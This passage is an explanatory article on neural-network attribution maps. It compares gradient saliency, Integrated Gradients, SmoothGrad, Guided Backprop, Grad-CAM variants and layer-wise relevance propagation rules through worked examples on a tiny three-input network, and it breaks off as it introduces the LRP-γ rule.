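# Relevance Propagation and Gradient Saliency: How Excitation Backprop, LRP and RAP Work and Why Their Maps Disagree

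## What an attribution map is

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for its importance to one chosen output of a neural network. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and researchers display the scores as a coloured overlay on the picture. An attribution map has several other names. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, list "saliency map", "interpretation map" and "heatmap" as synonyms, and add that some authors reserve "saliency map" for maps made from gradients alone.

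Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute such a map, and two methods often give different results for the same image and network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many of these disagreements to the methods' mathematical choices, which users rarely see. Understanding where those choices enter requires a rough picture of how a classifier computes a score from pixels.

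### From pixels to a score

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. The lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) use an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 numbers in total. The classifier turns these into one score per class, such as ten scores for ten kinds of object. The simplest classifier does this in one step. For each class, it multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds another number, the bias. A larger input raises the score if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. Training adjusts the weights and biases on labelled examples until the right class tends to get the highest score.

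A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Its output, called its activation, becomes an input to the next layer. The most common nonlinear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. With ReLU, a neuron may output zero for one image and a large value for the next. The weights that matter therefore differ from image to image, and the weights alone are not enough to determine a pixel's importance.

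According to the course notes in Stanford's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, the network is a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores, no matter how many layers it has. "Differentiable" means that we can calculate the gradient, which is how fast each score changes as each pixel changes.

Most networks for images use convolutional layers, which preserve the information about which pixels are neighbours, because a plain list of 3,072 numbers discards it. In the example by Li and colleagues, a filter covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours, so it has 75 weights and a bias. The layer slides this filter across the image and computes a weighted sum with the same weights at every position. The filter fits in 28 positions along each 32-pixel side, so the output is a grid of 28 by 28 numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Six filters give six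 such grids, which are called channels or feature maps. Filters in the first layer often respond to edges and colour contrasts, and those in deeper layers respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

Pooling layers, which shrink the grids, often sit between convolutional layers. Max pooling over blocks of 2 by 2 keeps only the largest number in each block. For example, a grid with the rows 1 1 2 4, 5 6 7 8, 3 2 1 0 and 1 2 3 4 becomes one with the rows 6 8 and 3 4. Deeper layers have coarser grids, and each of their cells depends on a larger patch of the original image. At the end, fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from all neurons of the previous layer, combine the remaining values into one raw score per class.

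This raw score is the logit. A last function, softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of "cat" therefore depends on the logits of all the classes, and a pixel can raise it just by lowering the logit for "dog". For this reason, Sarpong and Commey explain the logit rather than the probability.

Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and most of the methods below date from that period. Another design, the transformer, has since largely replaced convolutional networks.

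### What people use the maps for

The classic use of an attribution map is to catch a classifier that gives right answers for bad reasons. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a classifier on biased photographs, where wolves always stood in snow and huskies never did. The classifier had good accuracy, but it labelled huskies in snow as wolves and wolves without snow as huskies, and an explanation method marked the background as the reason. The other cases they describe involve unintentional biases. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, pictures of "chocolate sauce" often contain a spoon, and a map for that class highlighted the spoon. Some systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays turned out to depend on the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, when one would expect them to depend on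 the lungs.

Maps can also be used to measure things. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), Samek, Montavon and colleagues added up the scores inside and outside the box around each object in a set of photographs with 20 categories. For aeroplanes and sheep, most of the total lay inside the box. For chairs and sofas, much more of it lay outside, which the researchers took as a sign that the network used the rest of the room. Such sums make sense only if the scores are shares of some total, which isn't true of every kind of map.

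Attribution maps have a limited role in AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, considers attribution methods helpful for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but insufficient on their own for explaining internal computation. A map may show that the snow mattered, but not how the network represents snow or what the later layers do with that representation. The survey also raises the concern that different methods disagree. It still considers the maps useful as a first step, after which a researcher removes the highlighted features and tests whether they had the effect the map suggests.

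### Why no correct map exists in advance

Checking a classifier is easy in principle, because people have labelled the photographs. Explanations have no such labels to check against, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out. People can draw a box around the husky, but the evidence the network relies on is internal and, in the words of *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), "need not coincide with the annotated region". A map that highlighted the animal would have been wrong for the wolf classifier, because the classifier was relying on something else.

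The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example of how little one can tell by looking at an attribution map. A standard network correctly classified a photograph of ramen as "soup bowl". A method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks. Grad-CAM, another gradient method, highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network may have recognised the bowl by the eggs and chopsticks together, or by the shape of the rim plus some ingredients, and one can't tell which from the maps.

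People nonetheless judge maps by eye, which can mislead them. An odd-looking map may reflect a fault in the network or in the method, and Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, warn that people will favour whichever method matches their expectations, even if another reflects the network better. A map can also look right by chance. Brain lesions in scans and cancerous cells in tissue samples tend to stand out visually, and *Feature salience* (2026) raises the possibility that some methods have seemed successful on such images because they favour whatever stands out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists another known weakness of the field, which is that saliency maps can still look plausible after the network's weights are replaced with random ones.

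Researchers have partial substitutes for an answer key. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses artificial scenes in which the experimenters know the exact position of every object. Other researchers alter the pixels that a map ranks highly and measure what happens to the output. The first approach assumes that a network that answers correctly has used the objects it should, and the second assumes that the altered image is still a fair test of the network.

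Sarpong and Commey go further and call the question of which of two maps is correct "usually ill-posed". In their view, every method involves a decision about what importance means, such as what to compare the input with or what quantity to pass through the network. One map can still be better than another, but only as an answer to a specific question, and two quite different questions are in common use.

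### Two questions about the same image

An attribution map can show either how the output would change if an input changed slightly or how the present score divides among the inputs. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a network that detects cars. The first kind of map corresponds to the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" and the second to "what makes this image a car?"

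The answers can highlight different parts of an image. Samek and colleagues compared the two kinds of map on a photograph of a scooter in a street. The map of sensitivity to change gave high scores to areas of empty road. This is a fair answer to the first question, because painting motorbike-like shapes onto the road would raise the "scooter" score. The empty road contributes little to the photograph's existing score, and the map that divided up that score marked only scooter-like structures.

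An example with money from Ancona and colleagues makes the point without any image. Suppose that a person's capital in ten years is

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so C is $115,000. Where should the next dollar go? Into the second investment, where it returns $10 instead of $1.05. Which investment accounts for most of the $115,000? The first, with $105,000 against $10,000. The ranking reverses, and both answers are right. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of answer "local" and the second "global", which can confuse, since elsewhere in the field "global" often means an explanation of a whole model.

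In this formula, the second question has an obvious answer because the terms add up. A network with ReLU layers has no such obvious split. Its neurons combine several inputs and output either the combined value or zero, so someone has to choose how to divide each neuron's value among the inputs that produced it.

The methods fall into two families. Gradient methods use the chain rule to calculate how the output responds to a small change in each input or, in Grad-CAM, in each channel of a late convolutional layer. Relevance propagation passes the output score backwards, layer by layer, using other rules, which usually require the total to stay the same from one layer to the next. Montavon and colleagues compare this requirement, called conservation, to the law that the current flowing into a junction of a circuit must also flow out.

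Three propagation methods matter here:

- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a group of rules that divide each neuron's share of the score among the neurons feeding it, according to how much each contributed.
- Excitation Backprop passes the score back only along connections with positive weights.
- Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP) scores neurons by their influence relative to one another, with positive scores for the relevant ones and negative scores for the irrelevant ones.

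The families do not correspond exactly to the two questions. Multiplying each gradient by the value of its input is a gradient method, yet in the investment example it gives precisely the division into $105,000 and $10,000.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Real classifiers have far too many weights for anyone to follow a rule through them on paper. A network with three inputs, two hidden neurons (neurons between input and output) and one output is enough to show how the rules differ. One can think of the inputs as three pixel values and of the output y as the logit of one class. There are no biases. The hidden neurons are

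h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 3·x₂ + 2·x₃)

h₂ = ReLU(2·x₃)

and the output is y = h₁ − h₂. For the input x = (4, 1, 3) the forward pass, the calculation from input to output, runs as follows.

| Neuron | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1·4 + 3·1 + 2·3 = 13 | ReLU(13) = 13 |
| h₂ | 2·3 = 6 | ReLU(6) = 6 |
| y | 1·13 − 1·6 = 7 | 7 (no ReLU) |

Both hidden sums are positive, so ReLU changes nothing for this input. Inputs x₁ and x₂ reach the output only through h₁. Input x₃ feeds both hidden neurons, and because h₂ has a negative output weight, x₃ raises the score through one neuron and lowers it through the other.

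## Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM

Gradient saliency scores each input by how fast the output changes as that input changes. In the small network, raising x₁ by a tiny amount raises h₁ and y by the same amount, so the gradient for x₁ is 1. For x₂ it is 3. Raising x₃ raises h₁ and h₂ equally, and because y is h₁ minus h₂, the two effects cancel. The gradient is therefore (1, 3, 0), and x₂ ranks first.

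### The gradient as a product of weights and masks

The chain rule extends this reasoning to networks of any depth. The derivative of ReLU is 1 where a neuron's weighted sum is positive and 0 where it is negative. Going back through a layer therefore takes two multiplications, one by a mask of ones and zeros and one by the layer's weights. For a network with two hidden layers,

gradient = w · M₂ · W₂ · M₁ · W₁

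where w holds the output weights, W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the hidden layers, and M₁ and M₂ are their masks. The small network has one hidden layer, and both of its neurons are on, so the mask changes nothing:

(1, −1) · M · W = 1·(1, 3, 2) − 1·(0, 0, 2) = (1, 3, 0)

Only the masks depend on the image. If x₃ were −1 instead of 3, the weighted sum of h₂ would be −2, its mask entry would be 0, and the gradient would become (1, 3, 2). A neuron that is off passes no gradient back, even if a somewhat larger change in the input would switch it on.

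Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this calculation to a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They justified it by analogy with a linear model, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but near a given image it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the gradient. A colour photograph has three gradient values per pixel, so they kept the one with the largest absolute value. Computing the map takes a single backward pass.

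The same gradient can produce different pictures depending on how it is displayed. Taking absolute values discards the sign, which shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that this nevertheless gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, possibly because the sign depends on the surroundings. A dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard collection. The paper also recommends capping the values at about the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest and can otherwise leave the map almost entirely black.

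### Gradient × input

Multiplying each gradient by the value of its input gives (1·4, 3·1, 0·3) = (4, 3, 0). Now x₁ ranks first, and the scores add up to the output, y = 7. In this network, gradient × input divides the output among the inputs as it divided the $115,000 in the investment example. LRP-0, the simplest LRP rule, gives the same scores.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) interprets the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate is exact here because no weighted sum changes sign as an input goes to zero. Setting x₁ to zero lowers y from 7 to 3, setting x₂ to zero lowers it from 7 to 4, and setting x₃ to zero leaves it at 7.

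The scores add up to the output only because the network has no biases. For example, a single neuron ReLU(x − 10) with x = 11 outputs 1, but gradient × input gives x a score of 11, and the missing −10 belongs to the bias. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which presents the rival method DeepLIFT, criticises gradient × input for assigning potentially misleading importance to bias terms.

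Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives any pixel with value 0 a score of zero. If 0 encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball, as Smilkov and colleagues point out. The product tends to look sharper than the plain gradient, but some of that sharpness may come from edges in the photograph.

The zero for x₃ has a different cause. Its contributions of 6 and −6 through the two hidden neurons cancel. Both the gradient and gradient × input sum over these paths, so they give x₃ the same value as an input with no connection to the output.

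### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A gradient describes the network only in the immediate neighbourhood of the image. It can therefore miss an input that has already had its full effect, a problem known as saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal example with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient × input are both 0, even though only x could have raised the output from 0 to 1. Something similar can happen when a classifier already has plenty of evidence for a class, because a little more or less evidence hardly changes the score.

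Their solution, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between the two:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t·(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

As t runs from 0 to 1, the image changes from the baseline into the real input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over points on the line replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues used 20 to 300 gradient calculations, which brings the sum within 5% of the exact value, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019).

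On the small network with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives (4, 3, 0), the same as gradient × input. Both hidden neurons stay on between the baseline and the input, so the gradient never changes. The two methods also agree on any other ReLU network without biases, because shrinking the input towards zero can't change the sign of a weighted sum. They differ on real classifiers because those have biases.

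The result depends on the baseline. With (4, 0, 0) as the baseline instead of (0, 0, 0), the small network's scores are (0, 3, 0). The output at that baseline is already 4, so the scores add up to only the remaining 3, and x₁ scores zero because it has the same value in the input and the baseline. A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, as gradient × input does. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the network's output is near zero, but *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* still lists the choice as an open question.

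The case for Integrated Gradients rests on axioms, or properties that any attribution method ought to have. Its inventors chose this approach because they could not think of an experiment that would separate faults in the method from faults in the network or the altered images. Under one axiom, if the input and baseline differ in a single feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate this, as the saturation example shows. Under another, two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores, even if they are built differently. The original paper argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy a particular list of axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn,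 2023) supplied four new sets of axioms that do single it out.

Axioms don't settle every choice between attribution methods. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over all the orders, gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer "seems somewhat subjective".

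### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled, with high scores on scattered pixels that mean nothing to a human viewer. The speckle might accurately reflect how the network works, or it might come from gradients that vary erratically with small changes in the input.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied this variation in networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They calculated the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, with each value unrelated to the next, an effect they call gradient shattering.

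The masks explain why the gradients for two inputs become less correlated as a network gets deeper. Suppose each input switches on half the neurons in every layer, and a quarter of the neurons are on for both. Then only half the neurons that are on for one input are also on for the other. A path through the network contributes to both gradients only if every neuron along it is on for both inputs, so each additional layer halves the overlap. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that the correlation between the two gradients falls as 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers, which makes it about 0.001 after ten layers. The correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L, in suitably normalised residual networks (ResNets), which have extra connections that add a layer's input to its output.

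This analysis covers untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering, so it is only indirect evidence about trained classifiers. Smilkov and colleagues offer some direct evidence from a trained ImageNet classifier. They gradually added noise to an image, keeping it too faint for a person to see. The gradients for a single pixel fluctuated strongly as the noise increased, although the classifier gave the right answer at every step.

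If the gradient at one exact point is partly accidental, an average over nearby points may be more informative. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map for each copy, and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σⱼ M(x + noiseⱼ)

where M is the map for one image and the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when σ was 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, on 200 randomly chosen images, so their results show that the maps look cleaner and not that they are more accurate.

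Averaging also changes what the map measures. On the small network, faint noise leaves the gradient unchanged at (1, 3, 0). Stronger noise sometimes pushes x₃ below zero, which switches off h₂ and makes the gradient for x₃ equal to 2. If that happens in 5 of 50 copies, while h₁ stays on, the average for x₃ is 0.2. This average correctly describes the neighbourhood but not the image itself, where the gradient for x₃ is 0. Strong noise can also push pixels outside the valid range for images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the remaining speckle in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents a version that keeps every noisy copy within the valid range.

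### Guided Backprop

Another way to get a cleaner map is to change the gradient during the backward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) proposed Guided Backprop, which changes only how the gradient passes through ReLUs. An ordinary gradient stops at neurons that were off in the forward pass. DeconvNet, an earlier method, instead blocks negative signals from the layer above, whether or not the neuron was on. Guided Backprop blocks the signal in both cases. The table shows what each method passes back through a single neuron.

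| Weighted sum in forward pass | Signal from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −5 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the small network, the signals reaching h₁ and h₂ are 1 and −1. Guided Backprop blocks the negative signal, so only h₁ contributes and the map is (1, 3, 2). Input x₃ now scores higher than x₁, although a small change in x₃ has no effect on y.

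Springenberg and colleagues knew that Guided Backprop does not produce a true gradient, and call the result an "imputed version". They wanted to show which patterns activate a neuron deep in the network, and Guided Backprop gave much sharper pictures of these than either of the methods it combines. It has done poorly at explaining a classifier's decisions. In the comparison by Smilkov and colleagues, it was the weakest at separating two objects in the same photograph, and it later failed tests in which researchers randomised the network's weights.

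### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM avoids much of the noise by stopping the backward pass early, at a late convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe the following procedure:

1. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and record the activation Aₖ(p) of each channel k at each position p.
2. Calculate the gradient of the chosen class's logit y with respect to every one of these activations.
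3. Average the gradients of each channel over all its positions. This gives one weight per channel.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight and add up the channels at each position.
5. Replace negative totals with zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

As formulas, with Z for the number of positions:

wₖ = (1/Z) · Σₚ ∂y/∂Aₖ(p)

map(p) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(p) )

Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer because it is the deepest one that still preserves positions. It drops the negative totals because these probably mark evidence for other classes. Without this step, the share of ImageNet photographs for which the predicted class or the box drawn from the map was wrong rose from about 60% to 75%.

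A layer with two channels and two positions is enough to see the calculation at work.

| | Activations | Gradients | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Channel 2 | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | 0 |

Channel 1 gets a weight of 1 and channel 2 a weight of 0. The Grad-CAM map is therefore 1·(4, 0) + 0·(1, 3) = (4, 0), which assigns all the importance to the first position.

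Multiplying each gradient by its activation, without averaging the gradients first, gives a map of (7, 3). The first position gets 2·4 + (−1)·1 = 7 and the second gets 0·0 + 1·3 = 3. If a single linear layer without a bias follows, the logit is exactly 7 + 3 = 10. The second position contributes 3 of that, but Grad-CAM gives it 0 because the gradients of channel 2, −1 and 1, average to zero.

The opposite error is also possible. A channel with activations (4, 4) and gradients (2, 0) gets a weight of 1, and Grad-CAM marks both positions equally, although the second has no influence on the output.

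Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and named the position-by-position product HiResCAM. It is gradient × input, applied to a late layer instead of to the pixels. They proved that it shows exactly which positions in that layer's grid raised the score if only one fully connected layer follows. The proof does not cover individual pixels. In their experiments, Grad-CAM's highlighted areas were often bigger and rounder than HiResCAM's. For one photograph, Grad-CAM suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM also marked other parts of the picture.

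### When averaging does no harm

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks with a particular ending. In these networks, global average pooling reduces each channel of the last convolutional layer to its average, and one linear layer turns the averages into logits. If uₖ is the linear layer's weight for channel k, then, leaving out the bias,

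y = Σₖ uₖ · (1/Z) · Σₚ Aₖ(p)

CAM uses these weights directly, so its map is Σₖ uₖ · Aₖ(p).

In such a network, every position in channel k has the same effect on the logit, so the gradient is uₖ/Z at every position and averaging leaves it unchanged. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM (before it discards negative values) therefore give the same map, which is the CAM map divided by Z. Suppose the two channels above feed into such an ending with weights 6 and −2. The gradients are 3 everywhere in channel 1 and −1 everywhere in channel 2, so both methods give 3·(4, 0) − 1·(1, 3) = (11, −3). Grad-CAM then sets the negative value to zero, which gives (11, 0).

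The effect of the averaging therefore depends on the network. Standard ResNets have this ending, so at their last convolutional layer Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ only in how they treat negative values. VGG-16, an older classifier that Selvaraju and colleagues used in many of their experiments, ends in several fully connected layers instead, so the two maps can differ considerably.

### Resolution, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM

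Grad-CAM maps are coarse. In VGG-16 the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so a 224 by 224 pixel photograph gets 196 scores, one for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph blends neighbouring scores but adds no information. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that this low resolution is why their maps missed some bicycles, which have very thin frames. A map can also show where a cat is without showing why the network chose "tiger cat".

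A coarse map is enough for some purposes. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on image search results in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

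The two obvious ways to get finer detail both have drawbacks. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map. This brings out details such as stripes, but those details come from a method with known faults. Grad-CAM can also be applied to an earlier layer, which has a finer grid. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps located objects less well as they moved to earlier layers, and *Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) reports more noise in the maps from early ResNet layers.

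Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) were concerned that Grad-CAM neglects small or repeated objects, so their *Grad-CAM++* keeps one weight per channel but calculates it differently. In their example, three channels respond to different parts of a scene and are active at 15, 4 and 2 of the 80 positions in a grid, with a gradient of 1 at each active position. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the grid, so the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller regions fade from the map even though each active position matters equally. Grad-CAM++ instead takes a weighted sum of only the positive gradients, which can give all three channels the same weight here.

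The weighting factors come from second and third derivatives of the class score. These derivatives are zero for a network of ReLU and linear layers, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues pass the logit through an exponential. The factor for a position with gradient g then simplifies to 1/(2 + g·S), where S is the sum of the channel's activations. In the two-position example, S is 4 for both channels. Multiplying the factor by the gradient gives channel 1 a weight of 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2 and channel 2 a weight of 1/(2 + 4) ≈ 0.17, apart from a common factor that doesn't affect the map. The second position therefore reappears.

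LayerCAM, which Peng-Tao Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, weights each position in a channel separately instead of giving the whole channel one weight. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position, as HiResCAM does, but first replaces negative gradients with zero. These local weights make earlier layers more usable. *VR-FuseNet* (2025), a paper on diagnosing eye disease from retinal photographs, uses LayerCAM because it combines coarse location from deep layers with fine detail from shallow ones.

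The four methods give the following maps for the two-position example. The last column is the second position's score divided by the first's.

| Method | Map | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | (4, 0) | 0 |
| HiResCAM | (7, 3) | 0.43 |
| Grad-CAM++ | (0.97, 0.50) | 0.52 |
| LayerCAM | (8, 3) | 0.38 |

Such differences can change a study's conclusions. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much each network's maps changed between an early and a late stage of training. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. Their main measure was the area shared by the early and late highlighted regions, divided by the total area they cover. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, at 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201.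 With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201's maps were more stable than InceptionV3's, at 0.69 against 0.64.

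## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They treat the logit of the chosen class as a quantity of relevance, which is 7 in the small network. Conservation then requires that

7 = R(h₁) + R(h₂) = R(x₁) + R(x₂) + R(x₃)

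To guarantee this, Bach and colleagues require each neuron's relevance to equal both the sum of the portions it receives from above and the sum of the portions it passes down.

Many different maps can meet these conditions. The map (7, 0, 0) satisfies conservation, although it assigns no relevance to two of the inputs. So does a map that gives each input a third of the 7, regardless of what the network computes. Bach and colleagues accept this ambiguity and define LRP as any procedure that meets their conditions. The forms of LRP differ in the rule for splitting a neuron's relevance.

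### LRP-0

The simplest rule splits relevance in proportion to what each neuron contributed in the forward pass. If neuron j has activation aⱼ and a connection of weight wⱼₖ to neuron k in the next layer, its contribution is zⱼₖ = aⱼ·wⱼₖ. All the contributions to k, plus its bias, make up the weighted sum zₖ. LRP-0 is then

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

The small network outputs 13 − 6 = 7. Hidden neuron h₁ therefore receives a relevance of (13/7) × 7 = 13, and h₂ receives (−6/7) × 7 = −6. Negative relevance means that the neuron is evidence against the class.

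Relevance passes backward through the ReLUs unchanged, because a neuron that is on has an activation equal to its weighted sum. If a neuron is off, it contributed nothing to the layer above and has no relevance to pass on. The activation function affects a neuron's relevance only by determining how large its activation is. LRP needs no derivatives, and Bach and colleagues point out that it works even for activation functions with jumps.

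The relevance of the hidden neurons then divides among the inputs as follows.

| Input | From h₁ (13 units) | From h₂ (−6 units) | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4/13 · 13 = 4 | 0 | 4 |
| x₂ | 3/13 · 13 = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| x₃ | 6/13 · 13 = 6 | 6/6 · (−6) = −6 | 0 |

The result, (4, 3, 0), equals gradient × input, as LRP-0 does for any ReLU network. LRP-0 therefore has the same weaknesses, including noisy maps in deep networks. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) recommends it only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of a classifier.

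### Biases and the ε rule

Biases break exact conservation, just as they stop gradient × input scores from adding up to the output. For the earlier neuron ReLU(x − 10), LRP-0 gives x a score of 11, the same as gradient × input. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the bias's share over the inputs if necessary, but practitioners usually leave it out of the map and accept that the scores only approximately add up to the output.

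LRP-0 also becomes unstable when large contributions almost cancel. Suppose a neuron's inputs contribute 100 and −99, so that its weighted sum is 1. To pass on one unit of relevance, LRP-0 gives these inputs 100 and −99 units. LRP-ε limits this by adding a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as the weighted sum:

Rⱼ = Σₖ zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε·sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

With ε = 1, the two inputs get 50 and −49.5, and the stabilising term absorbs half of the relevance. The loss is largest where the weighted sum is small compared with ε, so neurons with weak or contradictory inputs fade from the map. Samek and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes the map sparser.

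### Separating positive and negative contributions

LRP-αβ avoids cancellation without losing relevance. It divides one share of the relevance among the positive contributions and another among the negative ones:

Rⱼ = Σₖ ( α · zⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁺ − β · zⱼₖ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁻ ) · Rₖ, with α − β = 1

Here zⱼₖ⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and zⱼₖ⁻ is the same for negative contributions. All the terms in a denominator have the same sign, so they can't cancel. The user can also choose α and β to set how much the evidence against a class counts. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so β = 1 here corresponds to β = −1 in their paper.

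With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative contributions drop out and LRP-αβ becomes the z⁺ rule. On the small network, h₁ makes the only positive contribution to the output, so it gets all 7 units and h₂ gets none. The inputs contributed 4, 3 and 6 to h₁, and they split the 7 units in that proportion:

(4/13 · 7, 3/13 · 7, 6/13 · 7) ≈ (2.15, 1.62, 3.23)

Input x₃ now ranks first, although LRP-0 assigned it zero relevance. The z⁺ rule counts the 6 that x₃ added to h₁ but ignores the 6 that it subtracted through h₂.

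The next table adds LRP-ε with ε = 1 and LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1. LRP-αβ needs an exception for the hidden neurons. They have no negative contributions for the β term to apply to, so the calculation here splits all their relevance among the positive ones.

| Rule | Hidden neurons | Inputs | Total at the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (13, −6) | (4, 3, 0) | 7 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (11.38, −5.25) | (3.25, 2.44, 0.38) | 6.06 |
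| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | (14, −7) | (4.31, 3.23, −0.54) | 7 |
| z⁺ rule | (7, 0) | (2.15, 1.62, 3.23) | 7 |

Depending on the rule, x₃ counts as irrelevant, slightly relevant, evidence against the class, or the most important input. Three of the four maps conserve relevance exactly, so we can't use conservation to choose among those three.

LRP-γ is a compromise, which Montavon, Binder and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, added later. It keeps the negative contributions but gives positive weights extra influence:

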